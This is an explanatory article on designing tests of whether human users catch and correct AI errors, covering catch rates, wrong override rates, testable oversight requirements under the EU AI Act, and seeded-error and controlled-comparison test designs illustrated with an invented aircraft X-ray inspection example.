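# Testing Whether Users Can Catch and Correct the Errors of an AI System

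## What an oversight test has to show

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring its outputs in use, judging whether they are right, and correcting, rejecting or stopping them when they are not. Developers of AI systems for medicine, aviation and other risky work often rely on the end user, the person who works with the outputs in operation, to catch and correct the system's mistakes. For example, the radiologist also reads the scan, the pilot can disregard the advice, and the maintenance inspector looks at the part herself. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee the AI systems the Act classes as high-risk.

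User oversight makes an AI system safer only if users do catch its errors, and an oversight test measures whether they do. Testers give real users a series of AI outputs that includes seeded errors, which are wrong outputs placed there on purpose and for which only the testers know the correct answer. The testers then measure two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that users both notice and correct within the time available. The wrong override rate is the share of correct outputs that users reject or change for the worse. A test needs both rates because a user who rejected every output would let no errors through but would make the system useless.

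### What makes oversight effective

A research seminar held in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, led to the framework paper *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). It offers a usable definition of human oversight as a deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight has to be deliberate, an organisation must give someone the job and train them for it; having a colleague who happens to be looking at the screen is not enough. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

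That measure is stricter than a count of errors. Users may catch nineteen of twenty wrong outputs and miss the one that kills a patient. A catch rate therefore means little until the testers know what harm each kind of error can cause. They learn this from the safety assessment, which identifies how a system can cause harm, how severe the harm is and how rare it must be.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly ambitious levels of human oversight. In a handover, the human takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means identifying inadequate behaviour while the system is running and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means that people intervene on wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that human and AI together do better than either would alone. A developer who claims that "the human remains in control" should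 say which level they mean. A pilot who takes over smoothly when an automatic system disconnects has not shown whether she would spot a plausible but wrong output while the system is still working.

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026), the report of the same seminar, lists four things a person needs in order to do this: epistemic access (the relevant facts are within reach), causal power (the person can change what happens), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Engineers can check much of the access and power by inspecting the system, but self-control and intentions show only in behaviour. Working conditions can also weaken them. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

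No experiment can determine what "sufficiently" means in the definition. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on the roles people play in running AI systems, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Someone with the authority to decide what score is sufficient must do so before the test.

### Four steps that can fail separately

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. For testing, it helps to divide that loop into the steps at which a user can fail even if every earlier step went well: noticing that an output may be wrong, judging correctly whether it is, choosing the right correction, and carrying it out in time. Their radiology example shows how separate these steps are. A radiologist works with an AI tool that analyses head CT scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions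 and gives a probability score. Suppose the engineers have tried the tool's override button a thousand times and it has never failed.

*Noticing.* The tool highlights nothing on a scan that contains a small bleed. The radiologist has forty scans waiting, so she glances at the unmarked image and signs off. Nothing prompts her to press the button. This is a typical case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself.

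*Judging.* On the next scan she does see a faint bright patch that the tool has left unmarked, and she hesitates. The low probability score persuades her that the patch is calcium and not blood. Again the button stays untouched, though this time she looked. (The mistake can also run the other way: the tool is right, she distrusts it, and a working button now lets her do damage.)

An oversight test has to show whether users can choose the right correction. For example, an AI tool marks a bleed on the left side of the brain, where there is none, and misses one on the right. The user recognises the mark as false, deletes it and reports a clear scan. The delete button worked as designed, but the report is still wrong because it omits the bleed on the right.

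*Carrying out the correction in time.* The radiologist gets everything right, but the emergency team acts on the tool's result before her correction reaches them. The button test is relevant only to this step, and it covers only part of it. It shows that the system accepts a correction once someone enters one, but not how long a busy radiologist takes to enter it.

Since each step depends on the ones before it, the rates multiply:

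catch rate = P(notice) × P(judge correctly, having noticed) × P(choose the right correction, having judged correctly) × P(finish in time, having chosen it)

In a hypothetical test, users notice 80% of wrong outputs, judge 90% of those correctly, choose the right correction for 90% of the outputs they judged correctly, and finish in time for 95% of those. The catch rate is then 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 62%. Making the last step perfect would raise it only to about 65%, because most of the loss occurs in earlier steps, which improving the button would not affect.

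Keeping the steps separate also makes failures easier to fix. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the person detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires that the person is able to act (authority, skill, willingness) and that a suitable intervention exists in the situation. If every radiologist in a test misses the same bleed because the viewer shows the image at too low a resolution, the information was never available, and a training course on automation bias would waste money.

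### Approving each output, or supervising

What an oversight test has to record depends on how the user can affect the AI system's outputs. Baum and Laux distinguish two arrangements by the human's causal role. In the first, usually called "human in the loop", no output takes effect without a human contribution, as when a recruiter must approve every rejection. In the second, usually called "human on the loop", the system acts on its outputs by default, and the human can prevent, change or override them. A computer that carries out a suggestion if the human approves has a human in the loop, while one that gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead has a human on the loop, even though the two screens may look much alike.

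At a gate, an output waits until the user acts, so a wrong output gets through only if somebody approves it, and the approval leaves a record. With a switch, the output goes through unless the user intervenes, so the log looks the same whether the user checked the output and accepted it or wasn't paying attention. Testers of a supervising user therefore need other evidence of what the user noticed, and they need to know exactly how long the user has to intervene.

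Baum and Laux go further and reserve the word "oversight" for the switch. They argue that a person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without genuine judgement, is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. According to a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2025), people easily become rubber stampers, and the AI Act presumes overseers with almost superhuman capacities. Whether a conscientious approver oversees is partly a matter of definition, and a tester can use the term for both roles as long as the requirement names the role. But the warning about rubber-stamping matters in practice, because a log full of human approvals is evidence that a gate exists but not that anyone caught an error at it.

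One person can hold both roles. Baum and Laux give the example of a vehicle that asks the driver to confirm each lane change (a gate) and picks its own route unless the driver objects (a switch). The same vehicle brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for any driver to correct it. The safety case for emergency braking therefore can't rely on the driver to catch errors as they happen, and no test is needed to show this. Baum and Laux also warn that a person who runs a process may lack the critical distance to oversee it. Where the front-line user has to do both, they suggest a second, independent reviewer at a higher level.

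### How software engineers test against requirements

In safety-critical software engineering, requirements-based testing is an established way to produce evidence for a claim. Testers derive every test case from a written requirement and set its pass criterion beforehand.

The requirement for the override button might read, "When the user rejects a finding, the system shall remove it from the report within one second." A test case sets up a situation, such as a report with one finding, and prescribes an action, such as pressing "reject". Before running the test, the testers write down the expected result, which is that the finding disappears within one second. If it takes three seconds, the test fails, even if three seconds seems reasonable to those present.

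Traceability is the record that links these pieces. NASA's software engineering handbook gives the example of DO-178C, the standard for certifying aircraft software, which requires traceability in both directions between requirements and tests. An assessor can trace requirements to tests to find requirements that nobody has tested, and trace tests back to requirements to find tests that support no claim. Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, describes the rest of the chain, in which each system requirement that software will implement is traced to high-level software requirements, then to low-level ones, and then to source code.

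Engineers also separate verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its requirements, while validation checks that the requirements and the system are right for the intended use. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* (2025), from an online reference for systems engineers, makes the same distinction. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives Barry Boehm's 1984 version, in which verification is the question "am I building the product right?" and validation is "am I building the right product?"

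Verification and validation both apply to oversight. Suppose a requirement calls for radiologists to catch 90% of the bleeds an AI tool misses. If they catch 93% in the test, verification has succeeded. But if the bleeds seeded in the test were all large, while the tool in daily use mostly misses small ones, validation has failed, and we can infer very little from the 93% about how many missed bleeds radiologists would catch in the hospital.

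### The user is part of what is under test

An oversight requirement concerns what a person does with the software, and people are less consistent than software. Given the same input and starting state, the reject function should do the same thing every time, so a single run of a test case can provide strong evidence. Radiologists differ from one another, and the same radiologist performs differently at nine in the morning and at the end of a night shift. Testers also can't simply repeat a trial, because a user who has already met a seeded error may recognise it the second time. The result of an oversight test therefore has to be a rate over many trials and several users, and like any rate it carries some uncertainty.

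An oversight test evaluates the user, interface, training and working procedure together, because what a user catches depends on what the interface shows, what the training covered, and how much time and authority the procedure allows. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat effectiveness as a joint product of human, technical and organisational factors. If the same radiologist switches to a viewer that hides the AI score until she has recorded her own reading, her catch rate may differ, so testers need to measure it again.

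A requirement such as "the user notices a missed bleed" is hard to fit into the usual chain of traceability because it cannot be traced to source code alone. Part of it traces to code (the display, the warning, the override function), part to a training syllabus, and part to a rule about how many scans one person reads in an hour. Each part can pass its own check (the button works, the course is completed and the staffing rule is signed) while the combination still lets errors through, which only a trial of the combination would reveal.

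### From checklists to tests with users

Assessors do not always run such trials. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible approaches ranging from simple checklists to empirical tests of oversight. The paper is about the EU AI Act, whose supporting standards were still in development at the time, but the same range applies to any approval that relies on a human user.

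At the checklist end, an auditor turns the legal text into items to tick off. Langer and colleagues give three examples: someone has told the overseer about the tendency to overtrust AI outputs, the overseer has received adequate training on what the system can and cannot do, and the system has a stop button. A ticked list is evidence that these measures exist. Checklists are cheap, and auditors already know how to use them. But an organisation can satisfy every item and still have users who catch very few errors. An overseer who knows about automation bias, for example, can still be subject to it. The list also has no natural end, because auditors can always add items, such as the overseer's skills or the longest permissible shift.

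For a real example, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, present a toolkit for companies that build AI systems to screen job applicants. They developed it with the software and compliance teams of a bank. It breaks seven articles and an annex of the AI Act down into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions, and developers answer with documents, evaluation results and risk analyses. Forty of the questions concern human oversight. Set against the four steps, a few of them look like this:

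| Step | Guiding question, in short | What a complete answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Does the interface design support oversight and reduce automation bias? | Whether recruiters notice a wrong score |
| Judging | How do overseers learn to interpret outputs and explanations correctly? | Whether they can tell a wrong score from a surprising but correct one |
| Choosing the correction | Can overseers adjust outputs, for instance by repairing a misread CV? | Whether the ranking is better afterwards |
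| Acting in time | How does the stop procedure work? | Whether a recruiter uses it before the rejections go out |

These are sensible questions, and a company that cannot answer them is not ready for a trial with users. But none of the forty covers what share of wrong scores a recruiter catches. The closest is a question in the toolkit's transparency section about how the developer verifies that recruiters interpret the output correctly. The suggested method is a survey after deployment, which would record what recruiters report about their understanding, not what they do with a wrong score.

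For empirical testing, Langer and colleagues envisage studies in which overseers monitor an AI system for a set time while researchers assess whether they detect erroneous outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining an output, to see which supports users best. These studies produce direct evidence of whether oversight is effective, but they are expensive and require people trained in experimental methods. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and a software update or a change of staff may make it necessary to test again. Some conclusions need several studies or a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies).

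The paper treats combining the two as the obvious remedy, with an empirical test supplementing a checklist where the checklist's results are not clear enough. It lists finding a workable middle ground among the tasks still to be done. But unclear results are a weak trigger for testing, because the dangerous case is a system that passes every item on the checklist while its users miss half the errors. It seems safer to base the decision on the claim being made. If the safety assessment relies on users catching a certain kind of error, that claim needs a trial with users. The checklist then serves as the entry condition, because it can identify basic faults, such as a missing stop button, before any radiologists are recruited for a trial.

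Langer and colleagues also warn that without a concrete standard, an organisation can defend any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible one. Setting a pass criterion before the test removes that defence, whatever kind of evidence is used.

Some requirements are hard to test with either approach because nobody can say what the right answer is. The paper's example is fairness, which has several definitions that cannot all hold at once. A tester of recruitment software can seed a CV from which the system has dropped a university degree, and everyone will agree on the correction. But the tester can seed an "unfair ranking" only after someone has chosen a definition of fairness, and the result will hold only for that definition.

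## Writing an oversight requirement that can be tested

A development team that copies the wording of Article 14 of the EU AI Act into its specification gets a requirement like "The user shall be able to oversee the system". No test can show that a system fails this requirement, because it doesn't specify a kind of error, a time limit or a score. If users miss most of the wrong outputs in a trial, the developer can still reply that the users were able to oversee the system and happened not to do it well. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and human oversight, Article 14 asks for a person who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. A safety assessment needs a person who does override the system when it is wrong.

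Even careful teams write vague requirements. University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements*, practical guidance for healthcare, gives these examples for an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care: clinicians shall receive training that helps to address over-reliance on AI, the system shall avoid alert fatigue, and clinicians need to stay in charge, for instance through a manual override. The guidance suggests asking clinicians for feedback on a prototype but adds that feedback alone is not enough. Feedback is a good way to find out whether these are the right requirements. But clinicians could like the training and the override button and still overlook a wrong dose, and the pump would still meet its requirements.

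EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses a stricter standard in its concept paper on machine learning, where a correct requirement is unambiguous, verifiable, unique, consistent with the other requirements and necessary. A team can quickly check whether an oversight requirement is verifiable by trying to describe a test result that would violate it. If nobody can, the requirement isn't finished.

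### An example: screening X-ray images of aircraft parts

The following example and its numbers are invented. A maintenance shop X-rays aircraft parts to look for hidden damage. An AI system screens each image and either clears the part or flags it and marks the suspected damage. An inspector sees the image and the AI's output, then confirms or overrides the AI's decision. No part returns to service until the inspector signs off on it.

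EASA describes a similar system, which would help inspectors find damage in thermographic images. The inspector decides whether the structure is free of defects, has only allowable damage, or needs a deeper inspection or repair. EASA warns that if the system classifies a detail as harmless, inspectors who trust the system may check less thoroughly than they do today.

In the X-ray example, the AI and the part can combine in four ways:

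| Part | AI output | Right response | Result of the wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | Clears it | Override: hold the part | Damaged part released |
| Damaged | Flags it | Confirm: hold the part | Damaged part released |
| Sound | Clears it | Confirm: release the part | Sound part held for nothing |
| Sound | Flags it | Override: release the part | Sound part held for nothing |

The safety claim is mainly about the first row, where the AI wrongly clears a damaged part and the inspector is the last person who can catch the error.

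### What the requirement must name

A testable version for the X-ray example has a statement of conditions and two numbered requirements:

> The users are inspectors who hold a certificate for X-ray inspection and have completed the one-day course on the AI tool. They work day or night shifts of up to eight hours and handle up to 15 images an hour. Requirement 1 applies when the AI clears a part that has a crack, or corrosion beyond the allowable limit. In at least 90% of these cases, inspectors shall hold the part and mark the damage within four minutes of opening the image. Requirement 2 applies when the AI clears a sound part. Inspectors shall hold the part in no more than 2% of these cases.

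This is much longer than "the user shall be able to oversee the system", but every part of it closes a loophole.

| Part of the requirement | In the example | Loophole if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| User group and training | Certified inspectors with the one-day course | The developer's own engineers could take the test |
| Kinds of error | Clearances of parts with cracks or excessive corrosion | Every seeded error could be large and obvious |
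| Correct response | Hold the part and mark the damage | Holding a part for the wrong reason would count as a catch |
| Time limit | Four minutes from opening the image | Inspectors could study each image for half an hour |
| Working conditions | Day or night shifts, up to 15 images an hour | The test could consist of ten images on a quiet morning |
| Minimum catch rate | 90% | Any score could pass |
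| Maximum wrong override rate | 2% of correct clearances | Inspectors could pass by holding every part |

The requirement should describe the user group by more than a job title. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the overseer is usually either an expert in the subject or someone trained to detect AI failures. The two would miss different errors, so a test result for one group doesn't carry over to the other. It also matters whether users can still do the job without the AI, because someone who can't find a fault unaided has little chance of finding one when the AI has reported no problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that generative models build and test, proposes measuring this ability directly by periodically giving reviewers seeded faults to find unaided.

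An oversight requirement can describe errors by type and size, for example as "a crack longer than 3 mm that the AI has not marked". EASA explains that aircraft manufacturers already define artificial defects this way for the test pieces that shops use to calibrate inspection equipment.

A time limit must be short enough that the correction comes before the harm, which in the X-ray shop means before the part leaves the bench, and long enough for a competent person to do the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the median review time with the time available, and holds that an action does not belong in a queue for human approval if a competent reviewer needs more time than is available. At 15 images an hour, the inspectors have four minutes per image. If a careful reading takes six, the shop should change the workload before paying for a test.

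The requirement should cover difficult working conditions. EASA points out that a lot of aircraft maintenance happens at night and that inspectors' attention changes over the day. Testing only the day shift would leave out the hours when the shop most needs to know how well its inspectors perform.

### Deriving the minimum catch rate from the safety assessment

The 90% in Requirement 1 comes from the safety assessment. A damaged part gets past both the AI and the inspector if the AI wrongly clears it and the inspector fails to catch the error. The requirement is therefore:

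AI error rate × (1 − catch rate) ≤ tolerated rate

Rearranging gives the minimum:

minimum catch rate = 1 − (tolerated rate ÷ AI error rate)

In the example, the AI wrongly clears 2% of damaged parts. The safety assessment allows the shop to release at most 0.2% of damaged parts after a wrong clearance. Inspectors can therefore miss at most one tenth of the wrong clearances (0.2 ÷ 2), so they must catch at least 90%.

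Both rates have to use the same denominator, which here is the number of damaged parts. Safety assessments often give a limit per part inspected or per flight hour instead, so the tester has to convert it. If 1% of incoming parts are damaged, 100,000 parts include 1,000 damaged ones. The AI wrongly clears 20 of them, the inspectors catch 18 of those 20, and the shop releases the other 2. A limit of 2 damaged parts released per 100,000 inspected therefore equals a limit of 0.2% of damaged parts.

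The AI error rate is an estimate, and EASA expects developers to use performance metrics that conservatively estimate how often each failure occurs. If the best estimate is 2% but the data are also compatible with 3%, the calculation should use 3%, which raises the minimum catch rate to 93.3%.

The formula also shows when a human check cannot close the gap. If the tolerated rate were 0.002%, inspectors would have to catch 99.9% of wrong clearances. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied the reading of breast X-rays with a computer aid and noted that readers may miss well over 10% of cancers. Inspecting aircraft parts is a different task, but a requirement of 99.9% for a visual search by one person is hard to believe. The developer would do better to improve the AI or add another independent check. (Whether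 an authority accepts such a calculation is a further question, as aviation is reluctant to put probabilities on human error.)

So far the calculation covers only the parts that the AI wrongly clears. Inspectors can also release a damaged part by overriding a correct flag. Strigini and colleagues include both routes in their model, where the reader's failure probability is:

P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(reader fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails)

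In the X-ray shop, the machine correctly flags 98% of damaged parts, so the first term can easily become the larger one. If inspectors cleared just 1% of those flagged parts, the shop would release another 0.98% of damaged parts, almost five times the 0.2% it tolerates from the machine's wrong clearances. The safety assessment needs a separate allowance for these inspector errors, and the shop can make them rarer by requiring a second inspector to agree before a flagged part is cleared.

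Requirement 2 limits how often inspectors hold sound parts that the AI correctly cleared. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight. In the X-ray example, suppose the AI correctly clears 95,000 of the 99,000 sound parts in a batch of 100,000. If inspectors hold 2% of those, they send 1,900 sound parts for another inspection while catching 18 damaged ones. At 10%, they would send 9,500. No safety formula gives the right maximum, so the shop sets it by how many extra inspections it can handle, in this case about 2,000 per 100,000 parts.

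### Separate targets for severe errors

An average catch rate can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose 90% of the AI's wrong clearances involve corrosion and 10% involve cracks, and inspectors catch 96% of the corrosion errors but only 40% of the crack errors. Their average catch rate is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 40%, or 90.4%, so they pass Requirement 1 even though they miss 60% of the cracks the AI wrongly cleared.

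Safety assessment already has a rule for this. As EASA puts it, the probability of a failure must be lower the more severe its effect is. The tester should therefore derive a minimum for each kind of error, using the AI's error rate and the tolerated rate for that kind:

| Damage | AI wrongly clears | Tolerated release after a wrong clearance | Minimum catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | 2.25% of corroded parts | 0.225% | 90% |
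| Crack | 1% of cracked parts | 0.02% | 98% |

If a fifth of damaged parts are cracked and the rest corroded, these figures are consistent with the AI's overall error rate of 2%. The inspectors who caught 40% of the wrongly cleared cracks would release 0.6% of cracked parts, 30 times the tolerated rate.

Each target needs enough test cases of its own, and a 98% target needs more than a 90% target does, so splitting errors into a dozen categories would make most trials unaffordable. It seems sensible to separate errors only when their consequences differ a lot or when users are likely to find one kind much harder to see.

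### When the user and the AI fail on the same cases

Developers sometimes base the catch rate on how often inspectors miss damage instead, and multiply that miss rate by the AI's. If the AI misses 2% of damaged parts and inspectors miss 5%, then by this calculation the shop would release 0.1% of damaged parts (2% × 5%), half the tolerated rate.

That multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the parts the AI misses are no harder for inspectors than other damaged parts. This is unlikely, because some damage, such as a faint crack behind a rivet, is hard for both the AI and the inspectors to see. In the next table, one damaged part in ten is hard for both, and the overall miss rates are still 2% for the AI and 5% for the inspectors.

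| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged parts | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| AI wrongly clears | 900 (1%) | 1,100 (11%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| Inspectors' miss rate | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| Parts both miss | 18 | 352 | 370 (0.37%) |

The shop releases 370 damaged parts, more than the 100 that the multiplication predicted and the 200 that the safety assessment allows. Inspectors find 95% of damaged parts overall but catch only 81.5% of those the AI wrongly clears, because the AI's misses are concentrated among the hard cases, where inspectors also do badly.

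A test with badly chosen errors produces the same mistake. If the testers seed only easy cases, the inspectors score 98%, and the formula predicts that the shop will release 0.04% of damaged parts, which is about a ninth of the true figure.

Strigini and colleagues express the difference as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(human misses) + covariance

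In the table, the covariance is 0.37% − 0.10%, or 0.27 percentage points. It would be zero if the failures were independent, and it can be negative if the AI is especially good at the cases people find hard. Strigini and colleagues note that such an AI could be very useful even if it were much worse on most other cases.

Strigini and colleagues doubt that it is feasible to estimate the covariance and correct for it. They also point out that even the corrected equation assumes that the machine's output does not change how the person reads the image. A reader who sees the output before making up her mind may search less carefully where the machine has marked nothing. Strigini and colleagues therefore use the conditional model, which needs the person's failure rate in the cases where the machine has failed. For the X-ray shop, this means showing inspectors parts that the AI really did clear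 wrongly, with the wrong clearance on the screen. A catch rate measured this way already includes both the shared difficulty and the influence of the AI, and can go straight into the formula.

This also means that the catch rate depends partly on the AI. Suppose the developer retrains the system so that it misses no easy cases but still misses the same 1,100 hard ones. Its error rate falls from 2% to 1.1%, and the shop releases 352 defective parts instead of 370. But the catch rate falls from 81.5% to 68%, because the remaining errors are the ones inspectors find hardest to catch. The minimum catch rate also changes, to 1 − 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 82%, so the inspectors are still well short of it.

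### Requirements without an agreed correct answer

Some oversight requirements don't fit this form because testers have no agreed answer to score the user against. "Detect unfair outputs" is one, since definitions of fairness conflict. Langer and colleagues add psychological requirements such as "remain aware of automation bias", which are hard to measure. A critic could conclude that testing covers only the easy part of oversight and that organisations will neglect the rest.

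The best way to test whether users are aware of automation bias is to test their behaviour. Automation bias matters because it makes people miss errors that they would otherwise catch, and testers can measure how often this happens. One group of inspectors reads a set of images of damaged parts without the AI, and a comparable group reads the same images while the screen shows the AI wrongly clearing each part. If the first group misses 32% of the damage and the second misses 40%, the wrong clearances have raised the miss rate by eight percentage points. The requirement can then read: "A wrong clearance shall raise the share of damaged parts that inspectors miss by no more than three percentage points."

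An advantage of such a test is that nobody needs to know why inspectors missed the damage. In *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues argue that calling these misses "over-reliance" may reflect a misunderstanding of their causes, and that training based on this term may leave some of those causes in place.

Asking users how confident they are is a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested an interface for checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. The interface spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and reported more confidence, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A survey of their confidence would still have favoured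 the new interface.

A behavioural test fits the purpose of oversight in Article 14, which is to prevent or minimise risks. The European Data Protection Supervisor likewise interprets effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). Article 14 also mentions awareness of automation bias, which a behavioural test doesn't measure, because an inspector may catch every error without ever having thought about that bias. An organisation can keep the training record to show that it has addressed awareness and use the behavioural test to support the safety claim.

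Fairness is harder to test because people can disagree about which outputs are unfair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat detecting inaccurate outputs and detecting unfair ones as signal detection problems, in which a person has to distinguish outputs that have the flaw from those that don't. An expert panel can settle which outputs count as unfair. For a recruitment tool, five experienced recruiters might independently judge 100 rankings against a written definition of unfairness, and the testers might keep only the rankings on which at least four agree.

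The panel's weakness is that it removes the disputed cases. If the recruiters agree on 60 of the 100 rankings, the catch rate applies only to those 60, which are probably the clearer ones. The testers should also report the other 40, because users will meet similar rankings at work. They should give participants the panel's definition of "correct" before the first trial, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people checking an AI agent had subjective and changing criteria for what counted as correct.

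Users cannot see some kinds of unfairness, whatever the panel decides. If a tool shortlists 30% of the men and 20% of equally qualified women, each ranking may look reasonable by itself. Gaube and colleagues assign the monitoring of group fairness to people who look at aggregate data over days or weeks. A requirement to detect this pattern should apply to those people, not to a recruiter who sees one ranking at a time.

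When neither approach works, the honest option is to keep the requirement and record that nobody has tested it and why. The safety assessment must then use a catch rate of zero for that kind of error, so the AI's own error rate has to be within the tolerated rate. For contested questions such as fairness, even this may be impossible to show, because nobody can measure the AI's error rate without an agreed answer. The developer can then restrict what the system does, or ask for written acceptance of the risk from someone with the authority to give it.

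## Choosing the test design

The X-ray shop needs to verify a minimum catch rate of 90% and a maximum wrong override rate of 2%. Only some of the five available test designs can measure such rates. Seeded-error tests and controlled comparisons can, while usability validation and full-task simulation mainly find faults in the system's design. Logs from trial operation can verify the shop's 2% limit but not its 90% minimum.

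### Scenario-based usability validation

Usability validation tests whether representative users can carry out the critical tasks, those where a mistake could cause serious harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects it for many medical devices.

The testers take the critical tasks from the safety assessment. For the X-ray tool, these might include holding a part that the AI has wrongly cleared, and going back to manual inspection when the AI stops responding. The testers recruit inspectors, give them the standard one-day course and let some time pass, since few inspectors will use the tool right after training. Each inspector then works through scenarios that contain every critical task, usually doing each task once and without help. An observer records each use error, meaning something the inspector did or failed to do that led to an unintended result. The observer also records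 close calls, for example when an inspector is about to sign off and then looks again. After the session, the observer interviews the inspector and traces each error to its cause.

Suppose 3 of 15 inspectors release a part with corrosion along its lower edge. In the interviews, all three say they never saw that edge, and the testers find that the green "cleared" banner covers it on smaller screens. From the 80% score alone, the testers would have known there was a problem but not what caused it. The developer moves the banner and repeats the scenario with new inspectors.

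Fifteen users are enough to find common faults. If a fault trips up a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n users runs into it is:

P(fault appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 15 users, this is 91% for a fault that trips up 15% of users, but only 26% for one that trips up 2%.

By the same arithmetic, a perfect result is only weak evidence of a high catch rate. If inspectors caught only 85% of wrong clearances, which is too few for Requirement 1, all 15 would still catch theirs in 9% of such tests. A badly written scenario can also remove the need to notice the error, for example if an inspector's task card reads "correct the AI's mistake."

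The sessions take days rather than months, which makes this the cheapest design that puts real users in front of the system.

### Seeded-error test

A seeded-error test measures both rates, so it can directly verify requirements like the shop's. The procedure is:

1. Collect realistic cases with known correct answers, including wrong AI outputs of every kind that the requirement names.
2. Write down what counts as a catch, the time limit and the pass criteria.
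3. Tell the users that the AI can be wrong, but not how often or where.
4. Let them work at the pace and under the conditions in the requirement, with the wrong outputs scattered unpredictably among correct ones.
5. Record every response and the time it took, and score it against the known answer.
6. Calculate the catch rate for each kind of error and the wrong override rate, and compare them with the criteria.

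Staff can give errors away without meaning to, for instance if a supervisor stops chatting whenever a seeded image comes up. *Integrated System Validation*, a 1997 report by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommends a double-blind procedure where possible, in which neither the participants nor the staff who deal with them know the details of the scenario. It also recommends a pilot study, preferably with people who will not take part in the real test.

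Testers seed errors because real ones are often too rare to wait for. In the shop's batch of 100,000 parts, the AI wrongly clears 20, or one in 5,000. At 15 images an hour, an inspector would see one about every 333 hours, which is 42 shifts. If the testers raise the share of wrong clearances to 5%, an eight-hour shift of 120 images contains six, and a test with 200 wrong clearances takes 34 shifts. These need not be 200 different images, because several inspectors can read the same one. However, people miss more targets when targets are rare, so inspectors who see six wrong clearances in a shift will probably catch a larger share than inspectors in daily work, who see one about every two months.

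Most of the resources for a test go to the users' time and to establishing the correct answers. Before an image can serve as a test case, somebody has to cut open the part it shows or check it in another reliable way.

If inspectors catch only 70% of the errors, testers can't tell why from the score alone. They can narrow down the causes by recording where the inspectors looked and interviewing them afterwards. But they still can't tell from this test whether the inspectors would have done better without the AI.

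### Controlled comparison

A catch rate of 70% doesn't show whether the AI is misleading inspectors. If inspectors find 85% of the damage in the same images without the AI, its wrong clearances are causing them to miss some. If they find only 55% without it, the damage is hard to see and the AI isn't to blame. Testers can distinguish these cases only with a controlled comparison, in which comparable inspectors examine the same images without the AI. The requirement from the previous section, that a wrong clearance may raise the miss rate by at most three percentage points, therefore needs a comparison as well.

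In a crossover design, each inspector works both with and without the AI. Differences in skill between inspectors then largely cancel out, because testers compare each inspector with herself. But inspectors may do better in the second session from practice or worse from fatigue. If everyone starts without the AI, testers will mistake these changes for effects of the AI.

Counterbalancing deals with this by having half the inspectors start with the AI and half without. A washout period, a break of days or weeks between the sessions, gives inspectors time to forget the images if they have to read the same ones twice. Testers can also avoid repeated images by dividing them into two sets of equal difficulty:

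| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A without the AI | Set B with the AI |
| 2 | Set A with the AI | Set B without the AI |
| 3 | Set B without the AI | Set A with the AI |
| 4 | Set B with the AI | Set A without the AI |

Across the four groups, each set appears equally often with and without the AI, and equally often in each session. A small difference in difficulty between the sets therefore doesn't favour either condition.

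Counterbalancing can't remove every effect of order. Inspectors who have spent a day with the AI may have stopped searching the corners of each image and may keep that habit when they work alone, while those who start alone have no such habit to carry over. Testers can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, which no earlier session has influenced. Learning during the test can also affect the data, so O'Hara and colleagues advise training participants until their performance stops improving.

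When carry-over is too strong, or a user can work under only one condition, testers compare separate groups. This takes more people, and the groups must be similar. In an example from O'Hara and colleagues, a below-average crew gets the easy scenarios and an above-average crew gets the difficult ones. Both succeed, so the design appears sound, but the below-average crew would have failed the difficult scenarios. Random assignment protects against this only when there are many crews, so testers with only a few should balance the groups deliberately.

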